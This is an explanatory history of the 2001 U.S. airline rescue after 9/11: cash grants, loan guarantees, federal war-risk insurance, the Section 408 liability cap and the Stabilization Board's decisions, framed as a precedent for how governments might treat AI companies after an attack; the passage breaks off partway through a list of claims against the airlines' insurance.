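# The airline bailout, liability cap and Victim Compensation Fund after 9/11, and what they suggest about AI companies after an attack

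## The airline crisis of September 2001 and the law that answered it

The U.S. Congress rescued the country's airlines with the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) after terrorists flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush signed the Stabilization Act on 22 September. It gave the airlines cash and access to federal loan guarantees, and limited what they could owe in court. It also created a public fund to compensate the injured and the families of the dead.

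Congress could have restrained the airlines instead of rescuing them. Airlines were responsible for the security of their own flights, and the hijackers had beaten that security four times in one morning. When someone turns an industry's product into a weapon, the government has to decide how much to protect the industry and how much to restrain it. It would face the same decision after an attack that used an AI system as the weapon, and the airline rescue left an unusually full record of how one government decided.

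### Eleven days in September

Nineteen men hijacked four airliners that morning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*. The first, American Airlines Flight 11, left its gate in Boston at 7:40, according to the official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission (2004). At 9:26 Jane Garvey, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered a ground stop, barring all takeoffs nationwide. At 9:45, she later told Congress, the FAA ordered all aircraft already in the air to land at the nearest airport. The United States had never before grounded all its civil aircraft. The trade magazine AIN (2007) gives two official counts of the aircraft in the air at the time, 4,546 and 4,873.

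Norman Mineta, the Secretary of Transportation, reopened the airspace at 11 a.m. on Thursday 13 September, according to FAA's *Statement of U.S. Secretary of Transportation Norman Y. Mineta* (2001). Flights resumed slowly, airport by airport, as each one tightened security, PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Airspace Reopened on Case-by-Case Basis* (2001) reports. While flights were grounded, the airlines were still paying for crews and aircraft that earned nothing. Their trade body, the Air Transport Association, put the industry's normal revenue at about $330 million a day and counted the first four days as a complete loss, or $1.32 billion. It assumed the airlines would lose 55% of their revenue for the rest of September. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives these figures in *Financial Management* (2001).

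On 14 September, with most of the fleet still grounded, the House of Representatives considered a bill for $15 billion in grants and credits. The airlines wanted $20 billion to $24 billion in loan guarantees, tax relief and cash, the State Department's International Information Programs reported. Shares in five major carriers fell 40% to 52% when the New York Stock Exchange reopened on 17 September.

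That same Monday, insurers gave notice that they were cancelling airlines' war-risk insurance. Ordinary aviation policies exclude losses from war, hijacking and terrorism, so airlines buy this cover as an extra. Before the attacks it cost about two cents a passenger, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. *Aviation War Risk Insurance* (2014), a Congressional Research Service report by Elias, Tang and Webel, explains that insurers could change or cancel the cover on seven days' notice if the danger had become radically worse. Most of the big insurers used this clause at the same time, the aviation journalist Wastnage reported, and gave North American airlines 48 hours more because the mail was disrupted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, gives 24 September as the day the cancellation took effect.

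Without war-risk cover, airlines could not in practice fly, because their aircraft loans and leases usually require it. The insurers offered a replacement, but it covered claims by people on the ground only up to $50 million, far below the $1 billion level that FlightGlobal used for comparison. From 24 September the Ex-Im Bank, a public lender that supports American exports, stopped requiring the usual minimum of war-risk cover for aircraft it had helped to finance, but private lenders had no duty to do the same.

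War-risk insurance also became much more expensive. GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003) found from insurers' invoices that the yearly war-risk bill of the 14 largest carriers rose about sixtyfold, from about $12 million to about $719 million. The new charge for liability alone was $1.25 for each passenger boarding. On 20 September, Insurance Journal's *London Market To Cancel Airlines’ War, Terrorist Risk Cover* (2001) had reported that a Lloyd's of London spokesman expected the cost to rise by "hundreds of a percent", which proved far too low.

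The airlines were also exposed to lawsuits. David Walker, the Comptroller General and head of GAO, told a Senate committee on 20 September that American and United, whose aircraft the hijackers had used, could face claims for deaths, injuries and destroyed property on an unprecedented scale, and that their insurance presumably had limits (Walker 2001, *Commercial Aviation*). The two companies' survival might depend on what a court found. Walker also warned that lenders and insurers would hold back until somebody settled how much an airline could owe for a future attack. The Stabilization Act would contain a different limit for each of these problems.

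Nobody could be sure how close the airline industry was to collapse. A congressional hearing on 19 September opened with the argument that a major part of it would fail within months without substantial aid (Federal News Service, 2001). In *Congress Should Balance Needs of Airlines, Taxpayers and Other Businesses* (2001), the consumer group Public Citizen told lawmakers that aid should be based on documented losses, not the industry's wish list. Both houses passed the bill on 21 September with very little opposition, according to Mattera's *The Big Bailout* (2001), which called it the largest rescue of an industry since the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Bush signed it two days before the insurance was due to lapse.

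### Old losses and new ones

In a November 2001 speech, *State Of the U.S. Commercial Airline Industry and Possible Issues*, Walker (2001) said that the September 11 attacks had "accelerated and aggravated" a decline already under way in the industry. Major carriers had also lost about $10 billion between 1990 and 1992. Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am shut down, and three more carriers entered bankruptcy proceedings. Nearly all the survivors made operating profits from 1993 to 1999, and most did so in every quarter of 2000.

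Then the economy slowed and fuel prices rose. Walker told the Senate that before the attacks, analysts were forecasting an industry loss of more than $2 billion for 2001, and that in the week after, they were forecasting more than $4 billion. By those forecasts, roughly half of the year's loss would have occurred without the attacks. Results also varied widely between airlines. Southwest and Continental still earned operating profits in the first half of the year, while United reported operating losses of over $600 million.

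Walker asked Congress to identify the losses that would not have occurred "but for" the attacks. Among these, he distinguished losses caused by the government's closure of the airspace from losses caused by people's fear of flying. The airlines' claim to compensation is stronger for the first kind, because a federal order had stopped them from operating. Congress paid for both kinds but excluded losses that the airlines would have had without the attacks.

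That exclusion calls for an estimate of a year that did not take place. GAO made one in the last week of September. It started from passenger carriers' revenue in the same period of 2000 and adjusted it by the change from year to year seen in the previous quarter, which put the existing slump into the baseline. It then assumed:

- no revenue at all for four days;
- half the usual passenger revenue for the rest of September;
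- a fall of 25%, 35% or 45% in the last three months of the year.

After subtracting savings on fuel, wages and other costs, GAO estimated losses from the attacks at $6.5 billion, $8.5 billion or $10.5 billion by 31 December. The trade association estimated $10.1 billion, which it described as its best case.

These estimates give a different picture from Walker's testimony. The airlines were already expected to lose about $2 billion, so by these estimates the attacks caused three quarters or more of the total loss. But the estimates are uncertain, because GAO had only a week, did not verify the underlying data, and had to guess how willing passengers would be to fly that autumn, which alone changes the result by $4 billion. They do support GAO's limited conclusion that losses from the attacks would probably reach the $5 billion in cash that Congress had already approved.

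Passenger airlines reported losses of more than $6 billion for 2001, and some analysts expected losses of nearly $7 billion for 2002, according to GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2002). Some carriers had been financially sound before the attacks and remained so. A second group had been sound but could no longer borrow on reasonable terms, and a third had already been weak before the attacks. In his November speech, Walker suggested that federal loan guarantees should go to the second group, and that each applicant should have to prove it belonged to it.

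### What a company can owe for someone else's crime

Under the law of negligence, an airline may have to pay for murders committed by a hijacker. A company is negligent when it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its place, and it must pay for the harm that results. Someone else's crime does not always excuse the company, because guarding against that crime may have been part of the care it owed.

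The person suing must first show that the company owed them a duty of care. A passenger can do this with little difficulty. An office worker in the World Trade Center had no dealings with American or United, and it was uncertain whether a court would decide that the airlines had a duty to protect people like him from a hijacked plane. A company's liability to such outsiders is called third-party liability. It frightens insurers because they know how many seats an aircraft has but can't know in advance what it will hit.

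A company is judgment-proof if the claims against it exceed everything it owns and all its insurance. A court can award the full amount, but the victims can't collect all of it. If an airline worth $2 billion causes $40 billion of damage, its victims will not be paid in full. The shortfall also affects the airline's incentives even before a disaster. Its owners would lose $2 billion whether the damage was $4 billion or $40 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to spend money on preventing the larger disaster.

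A liability cap is a legal limit on the total a company can be made to pay for one event. Victims or a third party, such as the taxpayer, must bear any loss above it. A cap below the company's full worth lets its owners keep assets that victims could otherwise have claimed, and gives the company less reason to be careful. Supporters of caps can argue that a cap near the company's full worth changes little, since the company could never have paid more.

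The weakening is a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Private insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, but the federal war-risk policies that airlines held from 2002 paid in full from the first dollar, as Elias and colleagues point out. Insurance probably wouldn't make an airline careless about hijackings, given the other harm a hijacking would do it. Carelessness about smaller losses is more plausible. In 2012 an airline employee who was wanted in connection with a homicide seized an unattended SkyWest jet at night and drove it through a fence into a terminal building, and the federal programme paid $9.6 million.

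Most American injury claims arise under state law. Preemption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Without it, a company could face fifty sets of rules, and a state could refuse to honour a national cap.

### The Act in outline

The Stabilization Act is short, about a dozen pages, and its first five titles carry everything of substance.

| Title | Subject | Main provisions |
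|---|---|---|
| I | Money | $5 billion in cash; up to $10 billion in loan guarantees |
| II | Insurance | Refunds of higher premiums; wider federal war-risk cover; a possible $100 million ceiling on third-party claims from later attacks |
| III | Tax | More time to hand over ticket and payroll taxes, until 15 November 2001 or, if the Treasury agreed, 15 January 2002 |
| IV | Victims | The Victim Compensation Fund; a cap on airlines' liability for 11 September |
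| V | Security | Support for $3 billion of spending on airline safety and security; a promise of further measures |

Title V has the least substance. It places no new security duty on any airline. The law that dealt with airport security came separately, on 19 November, so Congress protected the airlines before it passed the security rules.

### Title II: insurance for the next attack

Title IV limited claims from the 11 September attacks to the insurance that each airline carried. Title II covered future attacks, using three tools to keep aircraft flying while private insurers would not cover another attack at a price the airlines could afford.

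The first let the Secretary of Transportation reimburse an airline for the difference between its new premium and the one it had paid in the week of 4 to 10 September. Congress told him to take the money from an existing federal insurance fund but added nothing to it, so the FAA, which ran the scheme, could afford to cover only 30 days of higher premiums. GAO found that the FAA paid 183 carriers a total of $68 million, of which $58 million went to the 14 largest.

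Federal insurance mattered more. The FAA had long run a small war-risk programme for flights into dangerous places abroad. Title II let it insure domestic flights as well, once the Secretary of Transportation found that airlines could not buy third-party cover on reasonable terms. By early 2003 it had extended up to $113 billion of cover to 71 carriers. The FAA estimated that a single airline's claim could run from $500 million to $4 billion, but the fund behind the policies held about $194 million. After any serious attack, the Treasury would have had to pay the rest.

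The third tool, the ceiling, covered terrorist attacks on airlines in the 180 days after the Act became law. The Secretary could certify that an airline was a victim of terrorism and should not be responsible for more than $100 million in total third-party losses from one attack. The government then became responsible for everything above that amount, and no court could award punitive damages, the extra sums that punish a defendant. If an attack had done $3 billion of damage on the ground, an airline with a certificate and its insurers would have owed $100 million and the government $2.9 billion. The ceiling did not apply to passengers' claims.

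Under the Act, the Secretary "may" grant an airline the liability ceiling, which left him to judge the facts of each case after an attack. No airline, and no bank lending to one, could therefore count on the ceiling beforehand. He could presumably have refused it to an airline that had been reckless about security. But the U.S. Congress did not write that exception into the Act, and airlines did not have to meet a standard of care or pay a fee for the protection. A related section also let the Secretary limit the third-party liability of an airline's vendors, agents and subcontractors to the insurance they carried.

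The 180 days ran out on 21 March 2002. That November Congress rewrote the period to run from 22 September 2001 to the end of 2003. In 2003 it also allowed the Secretary to extend the ceiling to the manufacturer of the aircraft. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code section headed *Temporary insurance* list more than two dozen changes to the end date, including six in 2010. Some extended it by only a month. The last end date was 11 December 2014, more than thirteen years after the six-month measure began.

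No attack in that time seriously tested the FAA's war-risk insurance. Elias and colleagues report that the FAA paid three claims after 2001, for a little over $10 million in all, the largest for the SkyWest jet. Premiums had built the fund up to about $2.2 billion by July 2014, less than half the estimated $5.6 billion, adjusted for inflation, in aviation losses from 11 September. The law barred the FAA from charging an airline more than twice its June 2002 premium, and the agency said this cap had kept premiums too low for the risk.

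Private insurers had returned long before the federal programme closed, but airlines had little reason to leave the programme while the government charged less. The airlines' trade association objected in 2013 when the White House proposed to return the risk to the private market. Private prices then fell, and between April and August 2014 seventeen carriers dropped their federal policies, one of them because it had gone out of business. According to the FAA, the federal cover that airlines paid premiums for expired on the same day as the ceiling.

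Congress later kept a smaller version available. Since December 2022, if an airline's insurers cancel its war-risk cover, the Secretary of Transportation has been able to insure it for a single period of up to 90 days, at a rate based on the old premium. The U.S. Code section that creates this power does not cap the airline's liability.

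## Cash grants and loan guarantees for the airlines

Title I of the Stabilization Act offered the airlines $5 billion in cash grants and up to $10 billion in federal loan guarantees. An airline that proved its losses didn't have to repay its grant. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. A guarantee costs the government little unless the borrower defaults, and the government can charge for it. The airlines received more than nine-tenths of the cash but less than a sixth of the guarantees.

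### How the government divided the cash

The U.S. Congress split the cash into $4.5 billion for airlines that carried passengers and $500 million for airlines that carried only cargo. Each airline would receive the lesser of two amounts. One was the loss it could prove, from sworn financial statements or similar data, that the attacks had caused it between 11 September and 31 December 2001. The other was a ceiling based on its size. For a passenger airline:

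ceiling = $4.5 billion × (the airline's available seat miles in August 2001 ÷ the available seat miles of all such airlines)

An available seat mile is one seat flown one mile, whether or not anyone sits in it. An aircraft with 150 seats that flies 1,000 miles adds 150,000 to its airline's total. For cargo airlines, the formula multiplied the weight they actually carried by the distance. August was over before the attacks, so no passenger airline could raise its share by adding flights.

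An airline with a tenth of passenger capacity could receive at most $450 million. If it lost $600 million, it received $450 million and bore the other $150 million. If it lost $300 million, it received $300 million, and the unused $150 million did not go to other airlines. The government therefore could not spend the whole $5 billion, even though the industry lost more than that.

The Department of Transportation ran the programme and paid in rounds. From 1 October an airline could receive up to 50% of its maximum payment, and from 29 October up to 85%. The department paid the rest under rules issued in April 2002, when actual accounts had replaced estimates. By 5 October the ten largest airlines had received over $2 billion, according to Blair's *The Economics of Post-September 11 Financial Aid to Airlines*.

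GAO found that by August 2003 the Department had paid $4.6 billion to 448 recipients, including $4.1 billion to the major carriers. The majors had claimed losses of $5.6 billion, so they recovered about 73%. Eight of the 14 majors received the full amount of their allowed losses, while the other six reached their ceilings. The ceiling limited a larger share of recipients across the whole industry, setting the payment for 355 of the 448. The other 93 had losses below it. Congress took back $90 million of the unspent money in February 2003.

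### How the Department measured a loss

The Department compared the results an airline had forecast before 11 September with its actual results for the rest of the year. If an airline had expected to lose $50 million and lost $110 million, it could claim the $60 million difference. The forecast included the slump that had begun before the attacks, so in principle the grant did not pay for it.

The method depended on the quality of the forecasts. GAO illustrated this in 2004 with invented airlines, because the real claims were confidential. In its example, two airlines each took in $80 million after the attacks, but one had forecast revenue of $100 million and the other $105 million, so the more optimistic airline could claim $5 million more. The Department knew about this problem. It asked each airline for its two most recent forecasts and the actual results, and it revised or rebuilt many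 of the forecasts.

The Department also subtracted any costs that an airline saved after the attacks. In another GAO example, two airlines had each forecast revenue of $400 million and expenses of $450 million, a loss of $50 million. Both took in only $320 million, but one cut its expenses by 10% and the other by 5%.

| | Cut costs by 10% | Cut costs by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $85 million | $108 million |
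| Loss it could claim | $35 million | $58 million |
| Loss left after the grant | $50 million | $50 million |

The airline that cut more received $23 million less and ended up no better off. This is a clear case of moral hazard, because each dollar an airline saved reduced its grant by a dollar. But it applied only to airlines whose losses were below their ceilings. Most recipients had losses above their ceilings, so they received a fixed amount and kept whatever they saved. The Department also did not explain its reasoning on savings until April 2002, after the period for counting losses had ended, so the rule probably discouraged few cuts.

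The airlines and the Department disagreed more over aircraft values. Many aircraft were worth less after the attacks, and some airlines wanted to count this fall in value, called an impairment, as a loss. The Department generally refused. It reasoned that an aircraft loses value because it is expected to earn less, and the grant already replaced lost earnings, so covering impairments would pay airlines twice for the same loss. It was also hard to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the economic slowdown. The airlines replied that accounting standards treated impairments as real losses and that impairments made it harder for them to borrow.

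Three carriers challenged the Department in a federal appeals court. They also objected that it had subtracted gains made after flights resumed from losses incurred while the government had the airspace closed. The court had not ruled when GAO reported in June 2004, so GAO took no position on whether the rules were right and showed only that similar airlines could receive different amounts.

Some of those differences are easy to defend. Traffic fell further in the Northeast, so an airline based there lost more and received more. Others are harder to justify. GAO described two airlines with the same annual revenue and the same $10 million loss. The one that had flown more seat miles in August had a ceiling of $11 million, so it recovered its whole loss. The other had a ceiling of $8 million and had to absorb $2 million. The officials who ran the programme told GAO that its examples were typical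 of what they had seen.

### The Stabilization Board

For the guarantees, Congress created the Stabilization Board instead of using a formula. The chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, led it. The Secretary of the Treasury and the Secretary of Transportation had the other two votes, and the head of GAO sat on it without a vote. Any of them could send a deputy. The Board could guarantee a loan only if it decided that:

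- the airline could not reasonably get credit elsewhere;
- the borrowing was prudent;
- the guarantee was a necessary part of keeping a safe, efficient and viable commercial aviation system in the United States.

The loan guarantees also came with conditions that did not apply to the cash grants. To get a guarantee, an airline had to agree to limit the pay of any officer or employee who had earned more than $300,000 in 2000, unless an existing union contract set that person's pay. For two years from 11 September 2001, nobody in this group could earn more in any twelve months than they had in 2000, or receive severance worth more than twice their 2000 pay.

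The Board had to make sure, as far as practicable, that airlines paid the government for the risk it took. It could also ask for warrants, which would let taxpayers share in a recovery that their guarantee had made possible. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $3 and the shares rise to $10, the holder makes $7 a share, but the warrant is worth nothing if the shares stay below $3.

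Blair traces much of this design to the 1979 rescue of the carmaker Chrysler. Congress had set up a similar board then, and Chrysler had to win concessions from its banks, workers and suppliers before it could get loan guarantees. Chrysler repaid its loans, and the government made $311 million on its warrants. But Chrysler was a single company that had already run out of options, whereas in 2001 Congress offered help to a whole industry before knowing which airlines would need it, so the Board had to choose among them.

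The Federal Reserve and the Treasury, which held two of the Board's three votes, had opposed the bailout, according to *Bailing Out Congress* (Lewinsohn 2005), a defence of the Act in the Yale Law Journal. Lewinsohn reports that most of the Board's refusals came by two votes to one. The White House budget office wrote the detailed rules, which favoured airlines that could show both that they mattered to the economy and that they could cut costs.

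The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Air Transportation Stabilization Board* lists the Board's decisions on sixteen applicants, with dates. The Board refused nine and conditionally approved seven. Six of the seven took out guaranteed loans. The list shows no loan for the seventh, Evergreen International Airlines.

### America West and United

America West, the eighth-largest American airline, was the first to apply for a loan guarantee, on 13 November 2001. It had lost $55 million in the first half of the year, and the attacks ended a $200 million financing deal it had negotiated but not closed. It received $98 million in grants but was still losing more than $1 million a day.

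The airline first offered warrants for 10% of its shares at $6 each. On 28 December the Board approved the guarantee on condition that the warrants cover a third of the company, and the final terms let the government buy shares at $3 each for ten years. The airline also obtained about $600 million in concessions and contributions, including lower or later payments to aircraft lessors and other creditors, and tax breaks from state and local authorities. It accepted the Board's terms because it had five days left before debt payments of about $87 million fell due.

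Even on these terms, the vote was two to one. Peter Fisher, who represented the Treasury on the Board, feared the decision was "likely to impede, rather than promote, real progress" towards a viable air transport system. Other airlines had watched the negotiations closely, Blair writes, and the major carriers apparently concluded that a guarantee was no better for them than bankruptcy or a private deal with their creditors. By the spring of 2002 the Board had so few applications that its executive director resigned, saying he had "relatively little to do".

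United, the second-largest airline, applied on 24 June 2002, four days before the deadline. It asked the government to guarantee $1.8 billion of a $2 billion loan, more than the Board eventually guaranteed in total for all six airlines it approved. The Board turned United down on 4 December, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy five days later. An American airline can keep flying in bankruptcy while a court supervises cuts to its debts and costs. United asked again for a guarantee to help it leave bankruptcy, and the Board refused in June 2004. Lewinsohn reports that by then the steps United had taken in bankruptcy made it likely to succeed without the government's help.

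The Board was right about that, as United came out of bankruptcy in February 2006 without a guarantee. Lewinsohn's account of America West suggests why the Board treated the two airlines differently. America West already had cheap labour contracts and aircraft leases, so a bankruptcy court could have done little to reduce its costs, whereas United had much higher costs that it could cut in bankruptcy.

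### What the guarantees earned

The Board backed six loans. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Airline | Loan | Guarantee | Loan closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| America West | 429 | 380 | January 2002 |
| American Trans Air | 168 | 148.5 | November 2002 |
| Aloha | 45 | 40.5 | December 2002 |
| Frontier | 70 | 63 | February 2003 |
| US Airways | 1,000 | 900 | March 2003 |
| World | 30 | 27 | December 2003 |
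| Total | 1,742 | 1,559 | |

Published totals for the loan guarantees differ, mostly because of the one for America West. The U.S. Treasury's list omits that guarantee's amount, and the other five add up to $1.179 billion. Blair puts the America West guarantee at $390 million in one place and $380 million in another. The lower figure gives a total of $1.559 billion, which agrees with Lewinsohn's $1.56 billion. The pilots' union rounded the total up to $1.6 billion.

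Each guarantee covered about 90% of the loan or slightly less. The lenders would have lost some of their own money in a default, so they had a reason to check the airline's plans.

Frontier repaid its loan within a year, and Aloha repaid in April 2005. US Airways, which had by far the largest guarantee, filed for bankruptcy in August 2002, before its loan closed, and again in 2004. The second bankruptcy made the government's warrants in the airline worthless. US Airways merged with America West in 2005. The merged company then paid $116 million to buy back the government's America West warrants, according to the trade site AviationPros. That was about half their paper value in late 2003, when America West's shares were rising sharply.

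Private investors bought what remained of the America West and US Airways loans in October 2005. The Board received $180 million in interest and fees in that sale, according to AviationPros' *Federal Bail Out Helps Airlines Post Profits* (2006). In February 2006 the Board predicted a profit of about $300 million for the year. The $180 million and the $116 million from the warrants total $296 million, which may account for nearly all of that profit, though the Board did not confirm this.

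The guarantees very probably made money before the Board's running costs, although a forecast for one year does not settle how much the government lost on defaults. After two airlines had repaid and investors had bought the two largest loans, only the guarantees for American Trans Air and World remained, and these came to $175.5 million. Even if both airlines had defaulted and the government had recovered nothing, the $296 million would have covered the loss. The package as a whole still lost money, because the government gave away $4.6 billion in grants, and $300 million is less than a tenth of that.

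The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, called the profit an insult. The union argued that Congress had created the Board to help airlines through a disaster, and that the Board had withheld 84% of the money while employees gave up pay and pensions. The union has a point that profit is a poor measure of the Board's success, because a board that lends only to the safest applicants will make a profit whatever happens to the airlines it turns away. United's recovery is better evidence in the Board's favor, although United's workers might have disagreed.

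### Whether the money was justified

The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston argued against the aid while Congress was still negotiating it. In *Bailing Out the Airlines* (2001), an article for Brookings, a Washington research institute, they tested three possible reasons for it. The first was economic growth. They estimated that the airlines' contraction would cost the economy nearly 1% of its output, but they doubted that aid to airlines was the best way to make up for the loss. Another was that frightened investors and travellers might overestimate the danger of flying and so deprive a sound industry of money. They thought this was possible but that nobody could know whether it would happen.

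The remaining justification was the social goal of protecting industries from large losses caused by foreign attackers. Morrison and Winston asked why that goal should cover airlines and not hotels, car rental firms or restaurants. Lewinsohn also takes this problem seriously. Other industries had also been hurt. Travel agents estimated their losses at $437 million within days, and Boeing announced up to 30,000 job cuts. Many lawmakers answered that the government owed the airlines something because it had closed the airspace. Lewinsohn finds this argument weak, since few people would have flown that week anyway, and governments don't usually compensate shops that have to close while firefighters put out a fire nearby.

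A better reason for helping the airlines in particular, which some lawmakers also gave, was that much of the economy depends on air travel. Blair explains that each route makes the others more useful, because passengers can connect to more places, and that even people who rarely fly benefit from being able to. No single airline can charge for all of those benefits, so a purely private market may provide too little air service. The failure of one hotel chain does much less damage to other businesses.

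This reasoning supports keeping the network running, but it doesn't show that any particular airline should survive, because another carrier can often take over a failed airline's routes. Blair argues that once the government supports individual airlines, it almost inevitably has to decide which of them benefit the network and how to help them without subsidizing price wars against their rivals. She considers the grants less troubling than the loan guarantees, because every airline could receive a grant in proportion to its size, while the government had to decide on guarantees case by case.

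The Board's record supports her argument. It backed America West and refused Vanguard, National and Spirit, all smaller carriers, and National stopped flying in November 2002. Blair notes some evidence that larger and healthier airlines quietly lobbied the Board to let America West fail. The two airlines with the largest guarantees later merged, with the Board's approval. The Board may have chosen well, but it was deciding which airlines could borrow, and their rivals had a strong reason to try to influence it.

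Lewinsohn thinks the grants were not neutral either. The seat-mile formula counted empty seats in full, and the big, older airlines had been flying many of them before the attacks. He would have used revenue instead. No airline could receive more than its proven losses, which limited the distortion. But an efficient airline with full aircraft could reach its limit under the formula sooner than a wasteful one with similar revenue, and then had to absorb its remaining losses.

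Morrison and Winston would have suspended the taxes on tickets and fuel, so that lower fares would bring passengers back. They also suggested that the government could pay for extra security and for liability settlements with people who were neither passengers nor employees. The tax proposal has the advantage of helping airlines only if people fly, but people were staying home because of fear, not price. In a poll on 13 September, 39% of Americans said they planned to avoid flying over the next few months. Lewinsohn adds that other industries could easily have asked for the same tax break, and Amtrak, the Post Office and the steel industry were already asking for help.

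His main defence of the Act is that Congress wanted to prevent a string of bankruptcies straight after the attacks, not to save every airline. Bankruptcies then would have looked like a victory for the terrorists and frightened off more passengers. He also argues that delaying bankruptcies made economic sense, because the cash gave everyone time to find out how much demand would return. In late 2001 nobody knew how many people would fly in future, and a bankrupt airline would have struggled to find loans to keep operating, so courts might have closed airlines that could have recovered.

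Lewinsohn admits that the $5 billion was not based on a careful count of losses. In his reading, Congress and the White House agreed on the sum first, and the drafters extended the period to the end of December when analysts' figures showed that September's losses would fall short. The losses did turn out to be large enough, since the major airlines alone claimed $5.6 billion, though airlines had an obvious interest in claiming a lot. He also faults Congress for demanding no concessions from the airlines' lenders and unions, who benefited when the airlines stayed out of bankruptcy. The government had insisted on such concessions at Chrysler.

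He plays down the risk of moral hazard because the aid was a response to an attack that no airline had chosen or expected. That is fair for ordinary business risks, but airlines were responsible for the security of their flights, and they could collect grants without showing that they had done that job properly. If executives expected the same treatment after another attack, the grants would have given them less reason to spend money on preventing one.

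The bankruptcies that followed fit Lewinsohn's account but don't prove it. The industry had warned that as many as three large airlines might run out of cash within a week. No major carrier filed for bankruptcy between the attacks and the end of 2001. US Airways and United filed in 2002, and Delta and Northwest in September 2005. We would see this pattern whether the grants had bought time or the industry had exaggerated the danger. By August 2002 the airlines had raised about $11 billion privately, according to a newspaper editorial that Lewinsohn cites, which suggests that some could have managed without federal help. But lenders may have come back only because Congress had provided cash and limited the airlines' liability.

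Lewinsohn goes further and counts the later bankruptcies as a sign of success, since Congress had wanted market forces to return. But he could also have called it a success if the airlines had recovered, which makes his theory too easy to satisfy. His claim that delay would lead to better bankruptcies is easier to check, and the record supports it somewhat. United reorganised and kept flying, and US Airways survived two bankruptcies to merge with America West. The Delta and Northwest bankruptcies are much weaker evidence about the aid, because neither airline had applied for a guarantee, and both filed four years after the attacks and blamed rising fuel costs.

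Share prices don't settle the argument either. Lewinsohn calculates that shares in six large airlines fell by an average of 49% between the passage of the Act and October 2005, but that figure also reflects four years of fuel prices, competition from cheaper airlines and everything else that affected the industry. An event study would isolate the effect of the aid better, by comparing how far the shares moved in the few days around the announcement with how far they would normally have moved with the rest of the market. Even that would be difficult, because investors had been hearing about a possible rescue since 14 September and some of its value was probably in the price before Congress voted. And a good event study would measure only what the rescue was worth to shareholders, while the dispute is about whether it was worth $4.6 billion to taxpayers.

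## The cap on airline liability and the lawsuits it left open

Section 408 of the Stabilization Act capped each airline's liability for the 11 September attacks at the insurance it already carried. People could still sue, and they brought claims for more than $26 billion. The last case ended in December 2017, and no jury decided whether the airlines had been negligent.

### How section 408 worked

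Section 408, as Congress passed it in September 2001, begins with the liability cap. The cap applied to all claims combined, so each payment left less for the other claimants.

Section 408 capped an airline's liability at the limit of its insurance policy, but it did not grant immunity, which would have meant the airline owed nothing however careless it had been. A claimant who proved negligence could still collect from the airline's insurers. The airline also had to give evidence and risked a public verdict against it.

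The cap expressly included punitive damages. In 2007 bereaved families argued that Congress would not have mentioned punitive damages unless it meant to allow them. Alvin Hellerstein, the federal judge in charge of the cases, disagreed. Barry and Kwarta (2019), two of American Airlines' lawyers, explain his reasoning in their history, *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath*. New York law does not let insurance pay punitive damages, and section 408 did not let an airline owe more than its insurance, so no money could lawfully be used to pay them. He reached the same conclusion under Pennsylvania law.

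Congress also created a federal right to sue over the four crashes and made it the only remedy for damages. It did not write a new law of negligence, so courts had to apply the law of the state where each aircraft crashed, unless that law conflicted with federal law. Victims of the same plot therefore had different rights in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania. Virginia, for instance, does not allow claims against manufacturers under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, so Hellerstein dismissed such a claim over the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

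All the cases had to go to the federal district court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan, so that one judge could apply the cap consistently and keep track of how much insurance was left. But the rule did not cover every injury at the Trade Center site. In *Graybill v. City of New York*, Hellerstein (2002) sent a case back to state court because it involved a construction worker who was struck by a steel beam while clearing debris there.

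The cap did not protect anyone who had knowingly taken part in a conspiracy to hijack an aircraft or commit a terrorist act, so victims could sue the plotters and their backers for everything they owned.

A neighbouring section gave the government a right of subrogation, which lets whoever pays a victim's loss take over the victim's legal claim. After paying a family through the Victim Compensation Fund, the government could try to recover the money from the airlines. A member of the public warned in a comment to the U.S. Department of Justice that the government would then compete with victims for the same limited insurance and soon use it up. Congress later applied the cap to this right as well.

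### Who else received a cap

Once Congress had capped the airlines' liability, anyone with a large loss had a reason to sue other companies. Boeing had built the aircraft, airports had let the hijackers through, and the owners of the Trade Center had been responsible for its fireproofing and escape routes. In November 2001 Congress added caps for all of them to its new aviation security law, according to *Aviation security bill approved* in the trade journal Liability Risk and Insurance. For most of them, as for the airlines, the limit was the insurance they held before the attacks.

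The amended cap, in *49 U.S.C.A. § 40101*, covers aircraft manufacturers, including makers of parts, as well as airport owners and operators and anyone with a property interest in the Trade Center. When several companies cause a loss, one that has paid the victims can often sue the others for their share. The cap counts those claims too, so they could not make an airline pay more than its insurance coverage.

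Two of the new caps had special terms. The Trade Center's owners and leaseholders would lose their protection if the Attorney General found, after a hearing, that they had wilfully broken a contract to rebuild. New York City's liability was capped at its insurance coverage or $350 million, whichever was greater, so its cap had a minimum that the airlines' cap lacked.

Congress gave less protection to the private security firms that had screened passengers. The amended Act covers a firm only if it contracted directly with the FAA, started work by 17 February 2002, and was not barred from government contracts within six months of that date. Firms that failed these tests faced unlimited claims. The contractors who cleared the ruins were also not covered at first, but a later amendment capped their liability for the clean-up.

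### The insurance and the claims

Barry and Kwarta do not give the policy limit for each aircraft, but they describe a settlement in which the insurers of American Flight 11, which hit the North Tower, agreed to pay property owners and insurers 48% of $1.2 billion, or $576 million. That aircraft was therefore insured for at least $576 million. The examples below assume a round figure of $1.5 billion for each aircraft.

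Against that insurance, the claimants asked for:

- $13.7 billion for the Trade Center's leaseholders, for losses their own insurance had not covered;
- about $6 billion for businesses with too little insurance or none;
- $5.5 billion for insurers that had paid their customers and now wanted the money back;
- about $1 billion for the families in 96 wrongful death cases.

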